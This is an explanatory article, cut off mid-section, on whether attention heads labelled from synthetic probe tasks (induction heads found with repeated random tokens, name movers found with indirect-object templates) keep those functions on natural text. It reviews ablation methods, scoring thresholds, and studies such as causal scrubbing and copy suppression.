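# Do components labeled by synthetic probe tasks keep that function on natural data?

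## What is claimed when a component is given a label?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A language model with a few billion parameters has around a thousand attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a few hundred thousand neurons, which are smaller units. Engineers don't assign functions to these parts, which all develop together during training. Researchers name the parts in order to discuss them, calling one head an "induction head" and another a "retrieval head".

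Many of these names come from synthetic probe tasks, which are inputs that researchers build so that one function is needed and little else helps, such as a string of random tokens that repeats, a sentence template with a blank at the end, or a stray sentence in the middle of a long document. Researchers run the model on the input, see which parts respond, and name those parts after the task. People tend to keep using the names when they discuss natural data, meaning input of the kind the model was trained on or receives in use. For example, they discuss what "the induction heads" do while the model reads a contract or answers a patient. Whether a part does the same thing on natural data as it did on the test is an empirical question. Neuroscientists argued for years over a similar question about brain regions they had named after short tests in a scanner.

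### The parts that get names

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running total at a given position the residual stream. In a model with two layers it is a short sum:

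final vector = starting vector + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂)

The two terms for each layer are the outputs of its attention heads and its multilayer perceptron (MLP). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel in which each part reads the total so far, computes something, and adds its result. This lets experimenters change one term and let the rest of the model run.

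An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it divides a total attention weight of 1 among the current token and the tokens before it. It then copies information from those tokens, in proportion to their weights, into the residual stream at the current position. Separate parameters determine where a head attends and what it copies, so a head can attend to the right token and still write nothing useful about it.

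The MLP works on each position separately, and its units are neurons. In the standard account, given in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Many researchers therefore study learned features instead. These are directions in activation space (the space of possible internal vectors) that each seem to stand for one concept, and researchers usually extract them by training a second network on the first one's activations. Features are more speculative than heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads and neurons as architectural coordinates, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

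A component is any part of a model that a researcher can measure and alter separately. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task.

### Removing a component

Observing a component shows when it is active. To find out what it contributes, researchers remove it and see what the model does worse. This is called ablation, and it is tricky to choose what should replace the component's output, since later layers still need an input.

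Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) loosely compares it to a knockout experiment in genetics. Mean ablation replaces the output with the component's average output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on a different input.

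The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. Suppose one number in a head's output is usually about 5 and rises to 7 when the feature the head detects is present. Zero ablation sets the number to 0, mean ablation to 5, and resampling to its value on another input, perhaps 4.8. Only zero ablation also removes the constant 5, which later layers may depend on. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) summarizes the objection to zero ablation, which is that zero is an arbitrary value and can push the model far from any state it normally enters. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the comparison inputs. If those inputs are all English sentences, whatever the component contributes to English in general stays in place.

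*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) shows how far zero ablation and mean ablation can diverge in a small model. The study measured an induction head two-fifths of the way up the model on the standard test, which runs from 0 to 1. Zeroing the MLP in the lowest layer cut the head's score from 0.70 to 0.03, while replacing that MLP's output with its average gave a score of 0.80. The MLP was supplying a constant that the heads above it relied on, and it had little to do with recognizing repeats. Someone who ran only the zero ablation could easily have mislabeled the MLP.

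Removing almost any component does some damage, so a careful study also removes an equal number of randomly chosen components, ideally from the same layers, as a matched-random control. Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right when intact, 20% without the labeled components, and 60% without the random ones. The labeled components account for the 40-point difference between 60 and 20, which is half of the intact accuracy. Li and Subramani define their necessity score as this fraction.

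### The repeated-random-token test

The best-known label in the field is "induction head", which means a head that continues repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head attends to B and makes B a more likely next token.

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in a lower layer. At every position, the previous-token head attends one step back and writes which token came before into the residual stream. If B follows A, the residual stream at B then carries the information that A came before it. When A appears again, the induction head matches it to that information, attends to B and copies it.

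To test a head, a researcher draws a few tokens at random and writes the sequence out twice. With four tokens the result might be K R T M K R T M. The researcher runs the model on it and records the head's attention weights. For each token in the second copy there is one correct place to attend: the token that followed its first occurrence. With invented weights:

| Token in the second copy | Correct target in the first copy | Attention weight |
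|---|---|---|
| K (position 5) | R (position 2) | 0.9 |
| R (position 6) | T (position 3) | 0.7 |
| T (position 7) | M (position 4) | 0.8 |

The score is the average, (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.8. The final M is left out because the token after the first M is the second K, which belongs to the second copy. In general, for N tokens written twice, the score averages the N − 1 weights from position t to position t − N + 1, for t from N + 1 to 2N − 1. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) also uses N − 1 weights in its formula for sequences of 1,000 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.17 on the toy sequence. Real tests use longer sequences, so this chance level is close to zero.

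The researcher then averages over many random sequences and applies a cut-off. Olsson and colleagues, who introduced the test in this form, repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten examples. The test has changed little since. In November 2026 Fittschen and colleagues called it "the standard random-token probe" and ran it with 16 sequences of 128 tokens, each repeated once. The chance score was about 0.008, and they called any head that scored above 0.3 an induction head. They scored previous-token heads by attention to the preceding token and used a cut-off of 0.5.

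The 0.3 cut-off does not correspond to any boundary in the model. Olsson and colleagues noted that real heads fall on a continuum, though with a clear subset far above chance. A head that scores 0.31 gets the same label as one that scores 0.95. Other researchers use no fixed cut-off. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), for example, labels the k highest-scoring heads as induction heads. A top-k rule would label k heads this way even in a model that had no induction heads.

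The attention score also covers only half of the original definition. Olsson and colleagues required a head both to attend to the right token (prefix matching) and to raise that token's probability (copying). In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the right token but made it less likely. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) presents a method for finding the training examples that build up induction heads, which worked less well when the researchers scored heads on prefix matching alone.

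Adding the second criterion can sharply reduce the number of heads that qualify. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a head to reach the 95th percentile on both scores, and seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, did so. The prefix-matching cut-off alone would admit about fifty. "The induction heads of this model" can therefore mean seven heads or about fifty, depending on the criteria used, even before anyone tests them on natural text.

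### Why researchers use artificial inputs

The main reason to score heads on random tokens instead of real text is that a model can predict real text correctly in too many ways. After "Harry", a model may predict "Potter" because the pair occurred a page ago, because the pair appeared thousands of times in its training data, or because a surname fits the grammar. In a random sequence, only the earlier occurrence helps with the prediction. Olsson and colleagues chose random tokens to exclude heads that merely attend to earlier tokens that would plausibly come next.

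With random sequences, the experimenter also knows which earlier token each position should attend to, without human annotation or disputes over borderline cases, and can calculate what a head would score by chance.

The test can be used with different models and kinds of token. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) used repeated random sequences to score heads in four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested one model on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. Much the same heads stood out on all three inputs, though the strength of their scores varied. Because the test doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, Fittschen and colleagues could also score models whose vocabulary they had just reset.

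However, such text does not appear in ordinary use. Variengien, in *some common confusion about induction heads*, describes the sequences as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike what the model learned from. The test shows what a head does when a repeat is the only cue available. In ordinary prose, the repeat competes with grammar, topic and memorized phrases, all of which the experimenter removed.

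### Four claims behind one name

Olsson and colleagues were careful about what they had defined. They tied the term to narrow copying behavior on random sequences, and treated any wider role for these heads as a further hypothesis that needed evidence. Later users of a label are often less explicit, and a reader may take it to mean any of the following:

- **Presence:** on natural data, the component performs the function when the function is called for.
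- **Exclusivity:** on natural data the component does little else, so its activity signals the function.
- **Necessity:** the model performs the function clearly worse without the component.
- **Completeness:** the labeled components are the only ones that perform the function.

These claims are easy to confuse, but an office analogy helps separate them. Suppose a firm gives its staff only French letters to translate one morning. Marta translates them well, and from then on everyone calls her the French translator.

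In the weeks that follow, Marta may translate the French letters that arrive (presence) but spend most of her time on invoices. Exclusivity is then false, and a manager who sees her typing cannot infer that a French letter has come in. Conversely, Marta may work only on French, but the front desk may send her only the rare legal contract and give the ordinary French mail to someone else. The manager can then infer from seeing her work that something French has come in, but presence fails for most of the letters, so her being idle does not show that none has arrived.

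Marta can do the translating without being necessary, if a colleague steps in whenever she is ill. Necessity can also hold when the label is wrong. If Marta translates nothing but holds the only key to the mailroom, French correspondence collapses without her, yet "translator" is the wrong word for what she does. Completeness fails if Marta and Paul each handle half of the letters, because losing either one hurts the firm's work but a person who watches only Marta misses half the French. Completeness can also hold without necessity, when Marta does all the translating and a machine takes over on the days she is away.

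The mailroom case is common in real models. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. At the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits passed the necessity test against random controls on five of the six tasks. The difference between the damage to a task from removing its own circuit and the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits was 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. Most tasks depended mainly on components that other tasks also needed. Addition was the exception. Removing the components not shared with another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% for addition and by 25% for the other tasks. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks.

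Single neurons behaved differently. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did. But the neurons varied from one example to the next. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the neurons in any one example's circuit, so a label for that group would leave out most of the circuit in a given example.

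Researchers have separate measures for most of these claims, and one measure cannot substitute for another. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance lost when the component is removed, and specificity as the share of the component's total effect, across a range of behaviors, that falls on the behavior it is named for. Specificity is the closest measure to exclusivity, but it concerns the effects of an intervention, and anyone using the component's activity as a monitor needs to know how often it is active for other reasons. They also define sufficiency, the share of performance that remains when only the labeled components are kept. High sufficiency does not establish completeness, because a second set of components might do equally well alone. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work through a small example in which disrupting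 any of three components breaks a behavior, while restoring a single neuron is enough to repair it. As for completeness, Barez and colleagues say a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the variation in its target behavior.

In all these formulas, the "behavior" is a set of prompts. A necessity score computed on random sequences is therefore evidence only about random sequences, even if the ablation is sound. Evidence about ordinary text requires computing the score on ordinary text.

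The random-token score by itself is weaker still, and it establishes none of the four claims for natural data. The test includes no natural text, so it cannot show presence there. It exposes the head to only one kind of input, so it cannot show what else the head does. It does not involve removing the head, so it provides no evidence of necessity. Nor does a score below the cut-off show that a head lacks the function. Olsson and colleagues reported that some heads which did prefix matching on real data scored anomalously low on test sequences that lacked a start-of-sequence token, a formatting detail unrelated to induction. Establishing any of the claims requires a further experiment on ordinary text, such as the ablation on web pages in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026).

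## Do heads found on random tokens do induction in ordinary text?

A few researchers have run such experiments on induction heads. Their results mostly support the label for one job, continuing a passage that repeats earlier text word for word, but undercut several larger claims that people attach to it. "Induction head" also has two definitions, and people often cite evidence that a head meets one as evidence that it meets the other.

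### A mechanism and a behavior

Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in toy transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. In models that small, they could work out from the parameters how a previous-token head and an induction head work together. Under this first definition, an induction head is one half of that mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters, where nobody could read the algorithm off the weights, so they switched to defining induction heads by behavior. Any head that passes their random-token test for attention and copying counts as an induction head, whatever mechanism it uses.

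Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism that can produce the same behavior in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position right after it. The random-token test cannot distinguish between the two mechanisms.

Variengien wrote *some common confusion about induction heads* after meeting many people who wrongly believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism in large models. A typical text explains induction heads with the two-head mechanism, then adds that they may account for most of a model's in-context learning (its ability to predict better by using what came earlier in the prompt). The explanation comes from toy models, while the claim about in-context learning concerns heads that researchers identified by their behavior. Researchers still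 use both definitions. In November 2026, for example, Fittschen and colleagues explained induction with the two-head circuit but identified the heads by their random-token scores.

### Why random tokens might mislead

Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated processing that draws on grammar, topic and meaning, and "fall back" on induction when random tokens remove those cues. For example, a head might normally find an earlier passage similar in meaning to the current one and attend to what came next. In a repeated random sequence, the only similar passage is the exact copy, so the head would get a high induction score that doesn't measure its use of meaning.

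Olsson and colleagues had already found heads like this in a 40-layer model. They gave one of them the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model read the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that came next in meaning, and it jumped back and forth where the word order differed. They gave another head lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number encodes whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. Both heads also passed the random-token test:

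| Head | Prefix matching on random tokens | Copying on random tokens | Behavior on meaningful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Continues names and phrases that appeared earlier |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the next word in another language |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to earlier examples of the same category |

The head that only copies literally has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three. Ranking the heads by that score would not show which one translates.

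These are selected examples, and the category lines are themselves synthetic. Variengien adds that a few heads in GPT-2 small that researchers had named for moving names within a sentence also score as induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues and Variengien largely agree on the facts but interpret them differently. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the heads may run a general algorithm, "find something similar earlier and continue in the same way", which reduces to literal copying when the text repeats exactly. If so, the label is basically right but too narrow. Variengien treats a high score as only a starting point for investigating what a head does. On both views, the heads should still copy when ordinary text repeats itself, but if a head is also active during translation, its activity does not signal that the model is copying.

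### The textbook mechanism on web text

Redwood Research tested the two-head mechanism on web text using a method called causal scrubbing. Researchers state a hypothesis about which information a component depends on, then replace all the other information with values from an unrelated passage. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before.

The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The researchers identified two induction heads in the second layer from their attention patterns on a phrase that repeats the name "Dursley". They then listed tokens after which a simple induction rule predicts the next token better than a table of common word pairs, and measured the model's predictions only after those tokens. The model's average loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they fed the induction heads an unrelated passage. The gap of 0.053 is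 what the heads contribute at these positions, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of this gap it recovered.

The textbook mechanism makes three claims about a head's inputs. To choose where to attend, a head compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and it then copies a value from the positions that match. According to the textbook, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the output of the previous-token head, and the value only on the token being copied. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together:

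| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also runs four first-layer heads without any replacement | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces three of those four with a simple rule and restricts the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

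The four heads in the fourth row are the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token wherever those copies occur. Leaving these four heads unchanged recovers 91% of the gap, but makes the hypothesis vaguer because it no longer specifies what they do. The more specific hypothesis in the last row treats the three same-token heads as if they always attended to the current position, and still recovers 86%. Accounting for the previous-token head's odd behavior around quotation marks and the words "a" and "an" raised this to 89%.

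The 35% figure measures how completely the textbook account describes where these heads' inputs come from, not how often the heads do induction, so it bears on the mechanism much more than on the label. The researchers chose the heads by their behavior on text and tested them only after tokens where induction tends to help. They also said the heads probably do other things. The best evidence for the label here is the initial rise from 0.160 to 0.213, which shows that the heads helped predict real web text in one very small model.

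Other researchers have also found that induction heads match more than one token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens. Attention to a candidate token grew with the number of tokens before it that matched the current context. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small and found that one specialized in matches of two or more tokens, while the other mostly handled shorter ones.

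Matching several tokens helps in ordinary text because "the" may be followed by fifty different words on a page, while "the director of" is followed by one or two. In a short random sequence, a token rarely occurs twice within one copy, so matching a single token is enough. The random-token test therefore gives the same score to a head that matches only one token and a head that matches several.

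Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, also found that induction heads differ in which earlier occurrences they attend to. They repeated a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in the input to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. All of this still counts as induction, but "attends to whatever came next last time" poorly predicts where a given head will attend when there are several earlier occurrences.

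### Removing the heads on web text

Most ablations of induction heads also use synthetic sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, zeroing all the induction heads in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced performance on artificial token sequences to chance, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. The study examined only one type of natural-language sentence, in one model.

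The most direct test of the label comes from Yongzhong Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, published in May 2026. Xu built 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair A B appears once and A returns at the end. A head qualified if it gave B at least 50 times the attention B would get if attention were spread evenly. Four of the 256 heads qualified in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion at a time.

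On the synthetic sequences, the evidence for these four heads was weak. The intact model predicted B correctly only 4.8% of the time. Removing the four heads reduced this to zero, but removing four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.3%. Xu suggests that those layers contain many other heads that help with induction.

The result was much clearer on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Removing the four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing the matched-random heads. The effect on the correct token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) was 13.5 times as large. The effect was in the same direction in Pythia 410M, a smaller model. Xu concludes that the circuit found on synthetic sequences is the one that does induction on real text.

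This is good evidence for presence and necessity, but the size of the effect is less certain. A ratio can be large when both effects are small, and the ratio of 7.5 is based on one random draw of control heads. Xu checked how much such draws vary, but on the synthetic sequences and with a larger set of heads. In OLMoE, accuracy after random ablations ranged from 3.85% to 15.6%, and some ablations tripled the model's accuracy. A different draw could have given a ratio well above or below 7.5.

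Xu's conclusion is also limited because the effect was measured only where the correct next token had already appeared in the passage. That filter is loose, because it admits a second "the" even if a different word came before it each time. It also excludes every position where copying could not have helped, so the test cannot show what else the four heads do. Xu's own screen found at least one head with two functions. This head, in Pythia 410M, gave the first token of the text 287 times as much attention as an even split would, and the induction target 124 times as much. Its strongest pattern would classify it as a first-token head, but removing it alone halved the model's accuracy at induction.

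Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, provide some evidence about what induction heads do the rest of the time. They predicted the output of each head in GPT-2 small from its average behavior toward the tokens present, ignoring their order. They then measured how far the direction of the actual output departed from the prediction, with 0 meaning the same direction. A large departure means the head is responding to something particular about this context.

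On ordinary web text, the known induction heads had values in the bottom third of the model's 144 heads. When Adler and colleagues showed the model a chunk of real web text twice in a row, the four largest increases in value, between 0.48 and 0.64, were all in induction heads. These heads evidently respond to exact repetition of real words as well as random tokens, which supports presence. Their low values on unrepeated text would fit exclusivity, since they suggest that the heads do little that is specific to the context when there is nothing to copy. However, a head with a low value can still do real work. Heads that detect duplicate tokens do, and they have some of the lowest values in the model because "attend to copies of the current token" is easy to predict from averages.

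### Other heads that learn from context

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, and many people now take the label "induction head" to imply that claim. Three later studies attributed in-context learning to several kinds of head, or tried to train a model without the incentive to copy.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models copy whole words as well as single tokens. A rare word such as "waxwing" takes up three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained random tokens followed by such a word, then the same random tokens and the word's first token, "w". The researchers took one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same position in a run whose entire first half had been replaced with other random tokens.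 If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word, because a head that copies one token at a time would have promoted only "w" at that position. The researchers call heads that pass this test concept induction heads. They found token induction heads with a parallel test that used random tokens and measured the effect only on the next token.

In four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the two rankings had little overlap at the top. The models then completed lists of ten words with one set of heads removed at a time. Without the top token induction heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense tokens, but it still translated words and copied English ones. Without the concept induction heads, it could still copy but got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results for token heads in Pythia-6.9b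 were less clear.

Feucht and colleagues also asked the models to copy full sentences after removing the 32 strongest token induction heads. Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase, for example changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Token induction heads therefore seem necessary for copying exact wording but not for repeating content. Random tokens have no content, so a test that uses only random tokens can't detect the route that repeats content.

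The second division concerns few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model completes a new one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, inserted the recorded output, and measured how much this helped the model recover the correct answer.

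In seven of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two groups shared 5–15% of their heads. The scores were still correlated, with function-vector heads typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry task information.

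Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and also did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads lowered it much more. Removing induction heads without sparing the top function-vector heads had clearly lowered accuracy, which may explain why earlier studies credited induction heads with few-shot learning.

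The result was different on ordinary documents. Yin and Steinhardt measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token than the 50th in 10,000 examples from the Pile, a large collection of training text. Olsson and colleagues had used essentially the same measure of in-context learning. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. So induction heads do contribute to how models use earlier text, but it was a mistake to assume that a model's improvement over a document measures its ability to learn a task from examples.

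Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on that later fell, and no head changed in the opposite direction. These heads may have stopped doing induction and switched to a more useful function, or they may have gained other functions that spread their attention more widely and lowered their scores while they still did some induction. Yin and Steinhardt favor the first explanation, partly because function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much on their own. Under either explanation, a label assigned early in training may be wrong for the finished model.

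The third study, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), changed the training itself. It trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but for one of them, Hapax, it ignored errors on any token that completed a pair already seen in the same context window. If "Harry Potter" had appeared earlier, training did not reward the model for predicting "Potter" after a later "Harry". The rule excluded 31.7% of tokens.

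Hapax's final accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's. To check whether learning from fewer tokens alone explained this gap, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this third model scored 93.5% on the repetition test, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

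Hapax still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China. Its average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. In some tasks, the correct answer can appear by chance among the worked examples. When the researchers prevented this, Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, which suggests that the ordinary model had scored some of its points by copying. A model can evidently acquire this kind of few-shot learning without strong induction heads. However, the scores are low and the models fairly small. The main comparison also uses only one training run of each model, though a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models and some extra runs showed similar trends.

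In the same study, loss on held-out text after 5,000 steps was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 2.70 for the randomly masked model, and 3.76 for Hapax. The gap between Hapax and the other two overstates how much induction helps with ordinary text, because Hapax was trained only at positions where continuing an earlier pair was the wrong answer, which actively discouraged copying.

Adler and colleagues attribute their result to natural text rarely containing the repetition that induction heads respond to. The 31.7% figure seems to conflict with this explanation, but both could be right if many of the repeated pairs are phrases like "of the", which a model can predict without looking back. Any estimate of how often induction heads are useful for prediction in ordinary text therefore depends on what counts as a repeat.

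Şahin and colleagues also found reasons not to rely on the attention score alone. Six of the ten Hapax heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the correct token less likely, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model. They also gave an untrained model the output of a trained model's early layer, which contained information about previous tokens. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, still untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is far below any usual cut-off, but it means part of a head's score can reflect its random starting parameters and the information it receives.

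### Verdicts on the four claims

Heads that pass the full random-token test, for both attention and copying, generally also continue literal repetitions in ordinary text, with evidence from models of several sizes. The evidence is weaker for heads chosen by attention alone, since some of those suppress the token they attend to. It is reasonable to expect a particular labeled head to continue such repetitions, but this still needs a test because no study has checked every labeled head in a large model on ordinary text.

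Little evidence supports the claim that heads found on random tokens do only induction. The translation and pattern-matching heads are counterexamples, as is the Pythia head that mostly attends to the first token. The best evidence for the claim is the low readings for GPT-2 small's induction heads on unrepeated text, but these come from one small model and an indirect measure.

Heads found on random tokens are necessary for copying nonsense and reproducing exact wording, but not for translating words or repeating the gist of a sentence. Removing them also makes models worse at predicting web text where an earlier passage could help. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing them but keeping function-vector heads does little harm to few-shot learning.

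Heads found on random tokens don't account for all use of earlier text, because concept induction heads and function-vector heads do much of it. It is doubtful that they account even for all literal copying, since models can copy English words without their top token induction heads. The random-token test may also miss some heads that do induction. A researcher replying below *some common confusion about induction heads* described heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context in real text but score low on the induction test. Nobody in that discussion knew whether those heads were doing a form of induction that random tokens don't trigger or something else.

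## What do heads named on sentence templates do in ordinary text?

Researchers also name heads for what they do on sentence templates, which are English sentences with blanks for names, places and objects. Templates have the grammar and meaning that random tokens lack, but they are still synthetic because the experimenter decides in advance which word is correct and where it has already appeared in the sentence.

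The best-known template task uses sentences like "While Mary and John were working at the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. One can solve it by listing the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, performs this task. The researchers filled 15 templates with common first names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases. Across all cases, the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56, and the researchers used this logit difference to measure what each head contributed.

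### How the heads got their names

Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on the same template filled with three unrelated names. They let the change affect the final prediction directly but not through later heads. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) clearly pushed the prediction toward "Mary" over "John". These heads attended mainly to "Mary" and appeared to copy whatever they attended to. When the researchers passed other names through the heads' copying parameters, the same name came out among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

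Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attended to names, but they lowered the score of the name they attended to. On this task they lowered the score of the right answer, so Wang and colleagues called them "negative name movers". They speculated that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They picked out eight of these heads, using a cut-off they described as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four behaved much like the name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two attended mostly to "John".

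The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Besides the name movers and their backups, it includes duplicate-token heads, which detect that "John" has occurred before, and S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which steer the name movers away from "John". With everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit still produced 87% of the logit difference. The evidence that the circuit is complete was weaker. If it were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should do similar damage. For some sets of heads, the two results differed by as much as 3.09, which is most of the original logit difference of 3.56, so heads outside the circuit can evidently produce much of that difference.

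### A second synthetic test

Wang and colleagues also ran the model on random sequences of 100 tokens, each written twice. The results supported several of the labels. The two previous-token heads in the circuit had the highest previous-token scores in the model, and two of the duplicate-token heads were among the top three for attending to earlier copies of the current token.

Most of the name movers and backup name movers raised the score of the correct next token on these sequences, much as induction heads do, and the negative name movers lowered it. Few of the random tokens are names, so the label "name mover" already looked too narrow. These heads seemed to promote or suppress repeated tokens in general.

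But a second synthetic test doesn't establish what a head does in ordinary text. Head 0.10, which the researchers called a fuzzy duplicate-token head, did not stand out on random tokens. They then looked at its attention on OpenWebText, which approximates GPT-2's training data. The head mostly attended to the current token, but when that token was a repeated name, it attended to the name's previous occurrence. The function found with the template was real, but it did not show up on random tokens because it applies to names.

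### Head 10.7 on web pages

The most thorough check of a template label concerns the negative name mover 10.7. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined the head across OpenWebText and concluded that its main role is to stop the model from repeating words it has already seen. They describe a mechanism with three steps, which they illustrate with the phrase "All's fair in love and":

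1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war".

The same thing happens in the sentence about the store. The name movers predict "Mary", and 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. The template guarantees that the copied name is correct, so suppressing it always looks like a mistake. On web pages, the copied word is often wrong. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the model tends to predict "Adobe" again, and 10.7 lowers that word's score, which makes "passwords" more likely. On average, the head improves the model's predictions.

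McDougall and colleagues first looked at where the head helped most. They ranked positions in the web text by how much worse the model predicted the next token without the head's contribution, and sampled from the top 5%, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- A token from the earlier text was among the model's ten leading predictions just before the head acted.
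- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three. The sample came only from the 5% of positions where the head is most useful, so it doesn't show what the head does in the other 95%.

The head's parameters fit the same explanation. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token would put it among the ten that the head suppresses most. In web text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases. Many of the exceptions were words like "of" and "the", whose earlier appearance is little reason to predict them again.

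### What the 76.9% figure measures

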